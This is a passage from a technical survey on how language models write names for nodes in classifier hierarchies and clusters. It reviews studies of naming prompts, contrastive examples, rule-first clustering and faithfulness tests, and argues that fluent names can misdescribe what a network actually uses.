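Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*, varied the information in the prompt and compared the resulting names. Formal concept analysis takes a table of objects and their attributes and finds every group of objects that share a particular set of attributes. Each group has an exact definition, unlike a node in a neural network's tree, so one can check the group's name against its definition.

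Their data describe a few pizzerias, the pizzas they serve and the ingredients. One group consists of pizzerias that serve at least one pizza made only from vegan ingredients. Given this group alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named it "Vegan-Only Pizzeria" in one run and "Strict Vegan Pizzeria" in another. Both names are wrong, because a pizzeria in this group can also serve pizzas with cheese. When the model named all the groups together, over four runs it chose "Vegan Pizzeria" twice, "Vegan Pizza Pizzeria" once and "Vegan-Serving Pizzeria" once. None of these names includes "only", although "Vegan Pizzeria" can still be read that way. The last two names came from identical prompts, so differences in the information supplied don't explain all of the variation.

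Gutierrez and colleagues also compared prompts that describe a group by its shared attributes, by its members, or by both. They expect names based on members alone to be intuitive but fragile, and misleading when a member is untypical. Even with both in the prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 sometimes named a group after one member. It called the vegetarian ingredients available in summer "Summer Goat Cheese Ingredient", although the group also contains tomato and aubergine. Claude chose "Summer Vegetarian Ingredient", and all five human judges preferred it. This comparison is relevant to classifiers because a prompt made from class names can list only the node's members, since nobody has a list of the attributes that define the node.

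The two language models chose the same name for 16 of the 28 groups, and all five judges accepted 11 of those 16. For most of the others, the judges wanted more explicit wording, such as "Pizzeria serving Red Pizza". Agreement between two naming models is therefore a poor substitute for checking the names, at least in this small dataset. Gutierrez and colleagues also warn about names that refer to other names. If someone misnamed the vegan ingredients "Legumes-only", the pizzerias that serve them could become "Legumes-only serving", which contradicts the data.

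### A sample prompt

The prompt below combines these ingredients for the CIFAR-10 node over cat, dog and horse. It assumes for simplicity that the other three animals form a single sibling group.

> A clustering procedure grouped the classes of an image classifier by similarity. A group need not match any everyday category.
>
> Group to name: cat, dog, horse.
>
> Sibling group: bird, deer, frog.
>
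> Ancestors below the root: animal.
>
> Give a name of one to four words that is true of every class in the group and of no class in the sibling group. Do not list the classes. If you find no such name, answer "no common theme". Reply in JSON with a single field, "name".

The leaves determine which names satisfy the membership claim. They also help with ambiguous words. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the neighbouring classes usually show which one is meant. But two networks with the same tree would produce the same prompt, even if only one of them sent an image of a wolf to this node.

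Without the sibling group, "mammals" would be a good answer. The deer in the sibling group rules it out and makes "domesticated" a more likely answer. If the deer were in the group being named, "mammals" would fit again and "domesticated" would not. Including the siblings therefore makes the name more specific, but the naming model may base it on any difference between the two lists, including one that no photograph shows.

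Given the ancestor name "animal", the naming model can call a node "domesticated" instead of "domesticated animals", because the ancestor already separates animals from vehicles. This avoids repetition along a path, but the shorter name makes sense only with the names above it. In the pizzeria data, both language models shortened a name to "Pesto Pizza Pizzeria" and left "vegan" to the parent's name. If the parent's name had been wrong, readers could have misunderstood the child's name too.

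The four-word limit is the one Gutierrez and colleagues recommend for English, based on research into how many items people can hold in memory. A limit keeps the tree readable but favours ready-made categories over descriptions. For example, this prompt excludes the rival name "shaped like a cat, dog or horse", which has seven words, however well it might predict the routing.

The option to answer "no common theme" matters most for groups like frog, cat and airplane. The prompt that Fereidouni and colleagues print for their lowest groups lacks this option and asks for the dominant theme, which would favour "animals" here. With the option, the naming model can leave the node unnamed, which shows readers that the group needs a closer look. That answer would mean only that the model found no short phrase to fit the class names. The photographs might still share something that the class names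 don't reveal, such as a blue background.

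## Writing names from examples instead of class names

Showing the naming model some of the inputs that reach a node can reveal what a list of class names leaves out.

Class names can miss what the examples on a path have in common, as an experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler shows. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in photographs with a coloured patch, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network classified 96.5% of similarly patched test photographs correctly, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. When they grouped photographs by cluster path, one path held 4,526 dogs and 52 cats. "Blue patch" describes this path better than "dogs", because 4,576 of its 4,578 photographs had a blue patch, including at least 50 of the cats. Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew about the patches because they had added them. A naming model could have discovered them from the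 photographs, but not from the two class names alone.

### Comparing images side by side

Kroeger and Bindschaedler used a language model to name the clusters of their ImageNet classifier, where each path consists of four cluster numbers. The naming works as follows:

1. Find images whose paths differ at exactly one layer. For example, the paths X→5→7→74 differ only in X, the cluster at the first recorded layer.
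2. Treat each value of X as a branch and arrange the branches' images in a grid.
3. Show the grid to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ask for the single visual motif that best distinguishes each branch from the others.
4. Require a name of one to three words and forbid category names.

The paths ending in 5→7→74 had 13 branches. Their names included "Cool blue hues", "Warm red-orange tones", "Grayscale textures", "Brown wood tones", "Objects on white backdrop" and "Solid blue backgrounds".

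Without the ban on category names, the naming model could just name the objects in the pictures, which adds little to the classifier's own prediction. The ban pushes it towards colour, texture and composition. However, the ban also rules out the right answer when two branches differ in the kind of object they contain, which is more likely at later layers. One of the 13 names gpt-4o-mini produced, "Personal accessories", was a category name despite the ban.

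"Cool blue hues" and "Solid blue backgrounds" belong to different branches of the same grid. A photograph of an object on a plain blue background fits both, so a reader can't tell from the names which branch it would take, although the prompt asked for names that make this clear. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that some names are broad or overlap. Their conclusion that the names still capture the dominant visual differences rests on how well names and images seem to match, which is evidence that the names are plausible.

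### What contrast adds

If the naming model were given only one of the hair classifier's two groups of blond portraits, it would probably name either one "blond hair". That name would be true, but it would not explain why the network separates the groups. When the model is given both, the obvious answer is the difference in background, which is warm in one group and stark in the other.

The same approach would suit a node in a classifier's tree. The prompt could show photographs that went to the cat, dog and horse node next to photographs that went to its sibling. If most of the first set were taken indoors and most of the second outdoors, the naming model could propose "indoor", which it would be unlikely to produce from the six class names alone, as an alternative to "domesticated".

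A contrastive name can change when a cluster is compared with different clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler print a sample reply that names clusters 4, 15 and 17 "Solid blue backgrounds", "Warm red tones" and "Geometric patterns". In the 5→7→74 grid, the clusters with those numbers are named "Yellow-green palette", "Multiple duplicates" and "Personal accessories". Numbering restarts at each layer, so these may be different clusters. If they are the same ones, their names changed with the comparison.

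Contrast also doesn't show that a difference matters to the prediction. All the images in the 5→7→74 grid end in the same output cluster, 74, whatever their colours. The named differences existed at the first recorded layer but did not change any later cluster, although they may have changed the exact scores. In a classifier's tree, the children of a node lead to different classes, so a difference that determines the routing affects the tree's prediction.

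### Naming groups of words and texts

In an early test of naming from examples, *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used words as the examples. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a feature vector. They clustered these vectors by Ward's method into 600 groups per layer, then gave ChatGPT the words in each group and asked for a short name that best described the list.

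Three people judged ChatGPT's names for 269 groups that human annotators had already named in an earlier project. By majority vote, they accepted 244 of ChatGPT's names, or 90.7%. Of the accepted names, they considered 181 precise and 60 imprecise. They preferred ChatGPT's name for 82 groups and the human one for 58, and rated the two equal for 121. The judges agreed well on whether a name was acceptable (Fleiss' kappa of 0.71) but much less on whether it was precise (0.34). A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

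ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than current models, but some of its errors came from its prompts. It gave the name "Actions/Events in News Articles" to a group of third-person singular verbs, such as "says" and "goes", although the words shared a grammatical form rather than a topic. It named a group of numbers "Numerical Data", then changed the name to "Cricket Scores" when Mousi and colleagues added ten sentences containing the numbers. Adding sentences improved 11 of the 40 names they tried it on. In ten other cases, a content filter blocked the requests, including one for a group of words about crime and assault.

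The human annotators had found no meaning in 26 of the groups. Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT named 21 of these accurately, which they attribute to the amount of text it had learned from. But a capable writer can find a theme in almost any list of words, and a judge who reads the theme first may see it in the list. The judges looked at words and sentences, not at what BERT did with them, so their approval shows only that a name is plausible.

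Longer texts give the naming model more information. In *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora*, Haschka and Bakarji (2026) built trees from the abstracts of scientific papers from two universities. Their method finds dense groups of similar abstracts, then loosens the density requirement step by step so that the groups merge into broader ones. The language model Llama 4 Scout reads all the abstracts under each node and names the research field they share.

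One prompt fits about 1,500 abstracts, so Llama 4 Scout names larger nodes from random samples of 1,500. A node with n abstracts gets 3n/1,500 samples, so each abstract appears three times on average. For a node with 6,000 abstracts, Llama 4 Scout names each of the 12 samples separately, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, turns the 12 names into one overarching field. Naming the two trees used almost 96,000 text files and up to 80 high-end graphics processors at once.

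If the 12 samples are independent, the chance that a given abstract appears in none of them is 0.75¹², or about 3%. But an abstract can appear in a sample without affecting the name. If 5% of a node's abstracts were about musical acoustics, each sample would contain about 75 of them, and all 12 names could still be "materials science". The second model could not then recover the missing field, as with naming from the bottom up.

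### What a sample can miss

Most naming prompts contain far fewer examples. If a tenth of the inputs at a node differ from the rest, a random sample of ten misses all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With thirty examples, the probability falls to about 4%.

How the examples are chosen also matters. *HERCULES* (Petnehazi and Aradi, 2025) describes a program that clusters text, images or numbers and names each group from either random examples or those closest to its centre. Central examples are typical and make a clear name easier to find. But if the unusual tenth lies far from the centre, choosing central examples leaves it out every time the naming is repeated. It also leaves out the inputs near the border with a sibling, which are the hardest to route and the most useful for choosing between rival names.

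Petnehazi and Aradi also let users supply a "topic seed", a theme that steers the names. This can make a large collection easier to search for a particular purpose, but it is risky for explaining a classifier, because a user who suspects that a network relies on backgrounds could get a tree full of names about backgrounds. The program's topic alignment score would not catch this, since it measures how closely the descriptions match the seed.

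Sometimes it is best to give no name. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) build "latent task trees", which group a language model's training problems by the model's own internal representations. To name a cluster, they looked at ten representative problems and a picture of its most common words, with ChatGPT helping to summarise. They marked clusters without a clear dominant theme "???".

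One of their trees contains geometry problems with diagrams. Several clusters had little or ambiguous text, and the researchers could tell them apart only by looking at the diagrams. They take this as a sign that the model grouped the problems partly by visual properties.

McKenzie and colleagues do not use names to build their trees. They warn that an outside model's categories may reflect human habits, or its own way of organising problems, instead of how the model under study organises them. Giving the naming model more examples doesn't remove this risk, because it still selects which of their shared features to mention.

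### Writing the rule first

A language model can write a description first, rather than look for a name that fits an existing group, and another model can then find the inputs that fit the description. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) do this in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, for a task they call GoalEx. The user states a goal, such as grouping texts by emotion. A language model reads some of the texts and proposes 30 to 50 candidate descriptions. A second model answers yes or no to whether each text fits each description, and is told to answer no when uncertain. An optimisation program then selects a fixed number of descriptions so that each text fits roughly one.

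Their illustration has five short texts and four candidates:

| Text | Happiness | Boredom | Sadness | Strong emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interesting happened | no | yes | no | no |
| At peace after yoga | yes | no | no | no |
| Heartbroken and unable to sleep | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mildly gloomy on a rainy day | no | no | yes | no |
| Girlfriend agreed to marry | yes | no | no | yes |

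A text that fits none of the selected descriptions adds 1 to a penalty. A text that fits m > 1 of them adds λ(m − 1), with λ often set to 0.5. Happiness, boredom and sadness cover each text exactly once, so their penalty is 0. Replacing sadness with strong emotion leaves the gloomy text uncovered and covers the engagement text twice, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting groups explainable by construction. To check this, they showed people a text with two descriptions, one from its own group and one from a group that did not contain it. People chose the right description 80% of the time, compared with 71% and 56% for two conventional clustering methods. Guessing would give 50%. So the assigning model and human readers can disagree about whether a description fits.

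On 12 collections of real texts, the selected descriptions covered only 66% of texts on average. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation but note that leaving a text out may be better than forcing it into an incoherent group. A classifier's tree must include every class, so it cannot leave out classes that fit poorly.

The method may also miss real groups. In a collection of encyclopedia articles with 14 known topics, it merged animals and plants under "biology". It put "discusses the cycle of violence" on two levels when applied repeatedly to build a tree of arguments against spanking. It also created a group in that tree for texts that use rhetorical questions, which is not a reason against spanking.

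### When a rule only describes a split

*LogiPart*, by Tavares (2025), builds a whole tree of rules. At each node, a language model reads up to 14 texts, each cut to its first 350 words, and writes a statement that should be true of about half of them. A smaller model, trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, checks about 10% of the texts at the node. The remaining texts get their answers from similar checked texts. The node splits if the statement counts as true of between 10% and 90% of the texts. Otherwise the language model writes another statement, up to ten times.

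One version of the method comes close to node naming. It divides the texts into two collections by the similarity of their embeddings, then asks for a statement that is true of collection A and false of collection B. Tavares tried both keeping the original split, so that the statement only described it, and reassigning the texts according to the statement. The table gives the results as F1 scores for news articles on four topics. The scores run from 0 to 1 and here measure how well the leaves predict an article's topic.

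| | Articles used to build the tree | New articles, routed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original split kept | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Articles reassigned by the rule | 0.45–0.47 | 0.60 |

With the original split, the leaves matched the topics well, but the rules did not send new articles to the right leaves. Tavares concludes that describing groups after forming them is brittle. Results on a second collection, of newsgroup posts, partly support this. On new posts, the score with the original split fell from 0.46 to 0.24, but the tree with reassigned texts scored only 0.15. The scores also include the smaller model's mistakes in applying the rules. The fall is still a reason for caution about classifier trees, where node names also describe splits that were made without them.

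Reassigning the texts does not fully guarantee the match either, because the smaller model never checks most of them. In another test, a language model wrote new articles to fit all the rules on the way to a leaf, and 46% of them reached that leaf. When it wrote articles to imitate five real members of a leaf, only 4% did. This may mean that many real members don't fit their leaf's rules, since good imitations of members that did fit should usually have fitted too. Tavares takes the result as evidence that rules guide the writing better than examples do.

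A rule-first method therefore guarantees only that the inputs in a group fit its description, as far as the assigning model has checked them and judged them correctly. It does not show whether an existing classifier uses the rule. A language model could write "domesticated animals" and another model could collect matching photographs, even if no classifier had ever separated those photographs from the rest.

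### Matching written descriptions to a classifier

*Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) starts with written descriptions and revises them using an image classifier's features. A language model writes a tree of visual attributes for each class, so the tree for "dog" might include a wet nose and floppy ears. The method finds or generates 5 to 30 images for each attribute and passes them through the classifier's backbone to get feature vectors.

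It then assigns each training photograph of a dog to the attribute in the dog tree whose images have the closest features. It removes attributes that receive few photographs, along with everything beneath them, and the language model adds detail to those that receive the most. If two classes share an attribute, such as ears, the language model must also describe how the ears of one differ from those of the other. Yang and Wang repeat this revision five times.

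After the network predicts a class, the method explains the prediction by finding the closest attributes in that class's tree. The tree plays no part in the prediction. It also differs from an induced hierarchy in that its branches divide the attributes of one class instead of separating classes.

Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by the average distance between the features of test photographs and those of the attribute images, where lower is better. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, revising the trees improved the score from −0.822 to −1.329. But they note that the revision explicitly minimises this distance, so the improvement is largely expected. A short distance also doesn't show that the attribute matters to the network. Images found for a dog's wet nose probably show most of the dog, so their features could be close to those of other dog photographs even if the network doesn't use noses.

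In one example, the network mistook a white shark for a killer whale. The explanation listed fins, which the shark has, and wide tail flukes, which it does not. Yang and Wang suggest that the flukes point to an error in the network that someone could correct. But the method had searched only the killer whale tree, which contains flukes because the language model associates them with killer whales. The network may have responded to flukes, or flukes may just have been among the closest attributes available.

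They also retrain the network so that photographs with similar explanations get similar features. This raised a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.41 percentage points, to 77.33%. The retraining favours features organised around the written attributes, but, as with the tree supervision loss, the explanations then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

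## Why a fluent name can misdescribe a node

A language model can turn almost any short list of classes into a natural phrase, whether or not the classifier groups them for the reason the phrase suggests. If the prompt contains only class names, even a much better language model could not reliably avoid misdescribing the node.

### Two classifiers with one prompt

The argument has three premises:

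1. A naming model that receives only class names can draw on those names and on general knowledge, but on nothing else about the classifier.
2. Two classifiers can have the same tree and still respond to different cues in a photograph.
3. Two classifiers with the same tree produce the same prompts.

The naming model therefore has no information about which cue a node uses. Suppose two networks each have a node over airplane and bird, but one network responds to wings and the other to a background of sky. Both nodes would likely be named "flying things", because the prompts list the same two classes. But a photograph of an empty sky would tend to reach this node only in the second network.

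In terms of probability, the name depends on the cue only through the leaves, so

P(cue | leaves, name) = P(cue | leaves).

Once a reader has seen the leaves, the name adds no evidence about which cue the network responds to. If 70% of networks with this tree respond to wings and 30% to sky, a naming model that always answers "winged things" is right for 70% of them. No naming model can do better from class names alone. The equation assumes that the reader already has whatever information about the classes the naming model uses. Someone who has never heard of passerines can learn something about birds from a name that mentions them, but nothing about the network's cue.

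The second premise is easy to confirm for small trees. With two classes only one tree is possible, so the network that Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained on cats and dogs with coloured patches has the same tree as any ordinary cat-and-dog classifier. For larger networks, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes evidence that two networks can appear similar because the features they rely on occur together in the test images, even if each network uses those features to a different extent. Researchers created images that produced the same internal representations in one network but in which these features no longer occurred together. The measured similarity to the other network then dropped drastically.

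Adding photographs to the prompt doesn't always help. If both trees route every training photograph correctly, the same photographs of airplanes and birds reach the node in each tree, so the naming model still gets identical prompts. To tell which cue the node uses, it would need photographs that show wings or sky but not both.

### Why the grouping is still evidence

The best objection is that clustering groups a node's leaves because those classes tend to score high together, so their photographs probably share something that the backbone extracts. A language model can draw on a lot of information about what airplanes and birds have in common, so its name is an informed guess.

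Some experiments support this. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with some of its classes merged, for example airplane and dog. Complete neural collapse would have made the feature vectors of airplanes and dogs nearly identical, because the network never had to tell them apart. The researchers found signs of collapse, but the original classes remained partly distinct. A network can thus preserve similarities and differences among photographs even when the training task gives it no reason to. However, this result concerns feature vectors, and most of the trees here use class vectors. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that the distances between class vectors become more equal late in training.

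There is also evidence that the names language models write depend on the material they are given. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used blind ratings on a five-point scale to compare names that people and a language model wrote for concepts inside another language model. The language model's names scored 0.47 points higher on average. Its lead was 0.22 points when the words associated with a concept had little in common, and just over 0.5 points when they were more coherent. If the language model had ignored the words, its lead should not have depended on their coherence. But these ratings measure how well a name fits the evidence, so they show only that the names are plausible.

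The objection is partly right, because the leaves narrow down the possible cues and a good naming model can choose a likely one. But airplanes and birds share both wings and sky as visible cues, so we cannot tell from the leaves which of the two the network uses.

### Why similar weights can mislead

The distances between class vectors are also an imperfect guide to what a network does. Two networks can give every photograph the same scores and still produce different trees, as an invented example with three classes shows.

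| Class | Vector in network A | Vector in network B |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| bird | (1, −2) | (1, −0.5) |
| ship | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0.5) |

Network B is network A with the second number of each class vector divided by 4 and a backbone that multiplies the second number of each feature vector by 4. These changes cancel, so the inner products stay the same. When the class vectors are scaled to length 1, airplane in network A is 0.89 from ship and 1.79 from bird, so clustering joins airplane and ship. In network B the two distances are reversed, so clustering joins airplane and bird. A naming model might call the first group "vehicles" and the second "flying things", even though both networks give every photograph the same scores.

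Training usually restricts this freedom, for example by penalising large weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. For some kinds of solution, the similarities among internal representations varied unpredictably while the network's function stayed the same. These similarities were a reliable guide to function only when constraints allowed only one pattern of them.

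Features that are easy to compute can also dominate the distances. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to output one easy feature and one hard feature of its input. The easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the network's internal representations, although both had the same role in its output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. If image classifiers behave the same way, the tree could group airplane with bird because blue sky is easy to detect, even if the network relies just as much on shape.

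### Where common knowledge fails

A naming model's general knowledge helps only when the network works as people expect. Suppose a network uses the expected cue at 90 of its 100 nodes, and the model names all 100 after that cue. Then 90% of the names are right, but the ten wrong ones are at the nodes that someone checking the network most needs to know about.

Class names can sometimes reveal that the network is using an unusual cue. When the cue produces an unusual group, such as pencil and wire, a reader can see from the leaves that something needs explaining. The risk of accepting a wrong name is greatest when an unusual cue produces a sensible-looking group. For example, a node over ship and airplane looks reasonable whether the network responds to hulls and wings or to large areas of blue.

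Resemblance to human categories is poor evidence that a tree describes its model well. Schwalbe and colleagues took trees from 13 models that embed both images and text, and compared them with three human-made taxonomies. Trees that looked more like the taxonomies tended to preserve less of their model's accuracy, measured as the tree's accuracy divided by the model's. The correlation was about −0.6 for two of the taxonomies and −0.18 for the third.

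The source of the embeddings may explain part of this. Trees built from photographs kept 63% of the model's accuracy on average, against 39% for trees built from the text of class names. The study shows that the relations among class names can differ from how a model arranges photographs, and a naming model that receives only class names has to work from the relations among those names. The text trees matched the human taxonomies better, but only by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study doesn't show that sensible trees are usually wrong.

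### Correct structure with the wrong class names

A naming model might do better if it could read the network's weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places. The prompt did not mention the dataset or the classes. Claude had no tools and could not run the network, and Ahmed asked each question in a new session.

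Claude examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 and identified the dataset with 90% confidence. Part of its evidence was real. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Seven units in the last hidden layer had weights whose signs separated exactly these two groups, more units than showed any other sign pattern.

Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which left the network's accuracy at 82%. The vehicles were now at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7.

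| Output | Class in the standard order | Actual class after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | bird | airplane |
| 4 | deer | automobile |
| 5 | dog | ship |
| 7 | horse | truck |

Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 formed a group. It then concluded that the groups matched the standard CIFAR-10 order and described outputs 4, 5 and 7 as four-legged animals. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong, yet it reported 72% confidence in its overall answer. It noticed that the outputs it took for cat and dog seemed to oppose each other and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but never considered that the order might have changed.

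In a later session with the original order, Claude named all ten classes correctly but noted, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It said it had relied on the standard order to tell cat from dog and automobile from truck.

The same thing happened with less familiar images. Ahmed gave Claude a network that classified satellite photographs into six types of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described the images as photographs of animals, with 70% confidence. It found a feature it called "dark green" and correctly traced it to output 4, but it named that output "frog" when the class was trees. Claude also used a feature it called "blue" to support naming another output "bird", but the feature responded less to bluer images, and the output did not represent birds.

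These results come mostly from single runs with one model, and it may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand. The prompt in the reordering test also asked Claude to name a well-known dataset if the network's training data resembled one, which may have encouraged it to rely on CIFAR-10. Claude also saw the weights without the class names, which is almost the reverse of ordinary node naming. A node-naming prompt includes the class names but not the weights, so it would not produce this particular mix-up.

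The comparison is still useful, because in both tasks the language model is given a structure and supplies its meaning from memory. Claude's error shows that confirming the structure is correct does not confirm the meaning. In node naming, the clustering puts cat and dog together, but the naming model supplies the name "pets".

### Knowing a feature and finding it in a picture

A class name suggests many visual features, and a classifier may be poor at detecting some of them. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap within individual models. They used language models to write four decision trees, which people then corrected. Each node is a question about an object's appearance or type. They put the questions to three models that accept both images and text, under two conditions: with the class name but no image, and with an image but no class name.

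| Model | Correct from name, average of four datasets | Correct from image, average of four datasets | Correct from name, CIFAR-10 | Correct from image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 78.8% | 97.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 81.0% | 67.2% | 100% | 82.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision | 68.5% | 55.9% | 100% | 57.7% |

The average gaps were 9.5, 13.8 and 12.6 percentage points. The largest single gap was on CIFAR-10, where LLaMA answered 100% of questions correctly from the class name but only 57.7% from the image. One exception was handwritten digits, where LLaMA scored higher from images (40.7%) than from names (35.8%).

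A class name can also be a poor guide to what its members look like. On German traffic signs, GPT-4o answered only a third of the questions correctly for five classes of arrow sign, because the class names do not fully specify the signs' appearance.

The two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the models still had access to their earlier answers when working from names. Mesabah and colleagues treat the gap as a diagnostic measure, not an estimate of cause and effect. The models are also well behind the current best, which may have smaller gaps. The study doesn't test node names, but it shows that even a single model can correctly state that a class has a feature and fail to find that feature in a picture. When the naming model and the classifier are separate, there is even less reason to assume that the classifier detects the features the naming model describes.

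In Wang and Paschke's trees, the traits that contributed most to the prediction for a photograph of a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks", which the bird did not have. The language model had received training photographs when it wrote the traits, but this did not prevent the error. Wang and Paschke suggest that CLIP, which scores the traits, matches a whole image to a whole phrase without locating the feature in the image. Similarly, one of the leading traits for a correctly classified picture of bowling was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards.

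### Groups that have no obvious theme

Wan and colleagues found a node over frog, cat and airplane that poses a different problem, because it is hard to name what the three classes share.

A naming model could still produce a fluent name for a node that separates frogs, cats and airplanes from trucks and ships. "Things that leap or fly" is true of the first three classes and false of the other two, so it would pass a check against the leaves. But the name makes an odd group sound reasonable. A reader who saw only the three class names would probably suspect a problem with the network, while a reader who saw the name first might not.

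Language models often answer when they should not. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether they recognise questions that have no supported answer, and finds that reasoning models fail to do so. If a question is underspecified, the benchmark counts a single answer without a caveat as a failure. A request to name a node from its class names is underspecified whenever several cues fit. Wang and Paschke's procedure makes an unsupported name more likely because it prompts the model for a name at every node.

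Letting a model decline to answer helps only sometimes. Ahmed told Claude to say so if the weights did not support an answer. Claude listed every class as unknown for one satellite network that had barely begun training, but under the same instruction it described the accurate satellite network as a classifier of animals.

### Why accuracy does not vouch for a name

Wang and Paschke's random tree came close to their best tree on CIFAR-10, even though its groups were meaningless, because each node learns its own weights after the tree is fixed. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and CLIP represents each image by 512 numbers. Unless the ten average embeddings happen to be linearly dependent, some linear rule gives a score of +1 to the averages of any chosen classes and −1 to the rest. Such a rule then exists for each of the 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups. Individual photographs vary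 around the averages, so routing is not perfect, but a node can learn to separate frog, ship and horse from the other classes almost as well as it separates animals from vehicles. A naming model might call frog, ship and horse "outdoor subjects". The name would be true of the leaves and the tree would be accurate, even though the three classes had been grouped without regard to the photographs.

Bad groups cost more when there are many classes and each node has a limited number of traits to work with.

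| Dataset | Number of classes | Random tree | Tree from image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.82% | 92.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 69.97% | 72.16% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 60.35% | 71.24% |

The gap of almost 11 points on TinyImageNet is evidence that the chosen tree has better groups, but not that the names are accurate, because routing doesn't use the names.

Scores designed to measure explanations can mislead in a similar way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many features, each active only occasionally. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of ordinary language models and of copies with random weights. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described a sample of the features from examples.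 To score a description, the researchers marked words in a text and asked Llama whether the marks matched where the feature was active.

In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, although the scores separated the two better when the models were small. Scores were close to chance in a control where the same word received a different random embedding each time. The descriptions of the random networks could still be correct, because many features in those networks responded to one or a few specific words, which is easy to describe. But those networks had not learned anything, so a high score did not show that a description captured learned behaviour.

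A high rating for a trained tree's node names has the same weakness unless someone also rates names for a random tree. If the random tree's "outdoor subjects" scores as well as the trained tree's "animals", the score reflects how well language models summarise lists.

### Four kinds of error

Real trees contain several distinct kinds of misleading name.

| Error | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
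| Too broad | "Objects & Structures", in Wang and Paschke's TinyImageNet tree | It fits almost anything that is not alive |
| True of most leaves only | "Songbirds & Passerines", in their tree of bird species | The belted kingfisher beneath it is neither |
| Overlaps with a sibling | "Placental" against "Vertebrate", in a CIFAR-10 tree of Wan and colleagues | Every placental mammal is a vertebrate |
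| Right group, wrong cue | "Vehicle", for a node in another of their CIFAR-10 trees | The node also attracts pictures of empty seashores |

A broad name can make the wrong branch look reasonable. Wang and Paschke's model confused a parking meter and a reel when classifying one picture. Below "Objects & Structures", it gave 69% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% to "Structures & Vehicles". A parking meter could belong under either name, so a reader cannot tell from the names whether the model made its mistake at this split.

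The names of sibling nodes can overlap even when each name is accurate. If one node holds cat, deer, dog and horse, a WordNet look-up returns "placental". If its sibling holds bird and frog, which have less in common, the look-up returns "vertebrate". A cat fits both names, so together they misdescribe the choice between the two nodes.

The photographs in the seashore example belong to a class that was absent from the network's training data. The tree sent 88% of them to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as "vehicle with blue context", and most ended at ship, although the photographs contained no objects. A tree has to send every picture somewhere, so a single seashore at "vehicle" would mean little. But because so many went to the same group, it seems that water or the colour blue was enough for the tree to send them there.

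A careful reader can catch the first three errors in the table by comparing each name with the leaves under the node and its sibling. This comparison does not reveal the wrong cue, because the name "vehicle" fits ships whether the network responds to the hull or to the sea.

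## Testing a name on classes the model has not seen

The name "vehicle" implies that a node separating vehicles from animals should send photographs of trams to the vehicle side, even if the network never trained on trams. New classes are a harder test than new photographs of known classes, because a node can sort the known classes correctly without relying on anything they have in common. *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image models that follow the evolutionary tree. If lion and bobcat are the only members of the cat family in the data, a detector for manes and a detector for spotted backs can together recognise the whole family. "Cat family" would look like the right name, but the node might fail to recognise an adult puma, which has neither feature.

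### Four steps and a score

Wan and colleagues test a node's name as follows:

1. State a hypothesis about what the node separates, such as "animal rather than vehicle". It can come from WordNet or from a person who has read the list of leaves under each child.
2. Collect photographs of classes that the hypothesis covers but the network did not train on. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, elephants are an unseen kind of animal.
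3. Pass each photograph through the node and check whether it picks the child that the hypothesis predicts.
4. Calculate the share of photographs that went to the predicted child. If the share is low, repeat the test with a different hypothesis.

The steps work in the same way if a language model wrote the name. For a node with children a and b, whose names are A and B, the score is

(photographs of A sent to a + photographs of B sent to b) / (photographs of A + photographs of B).

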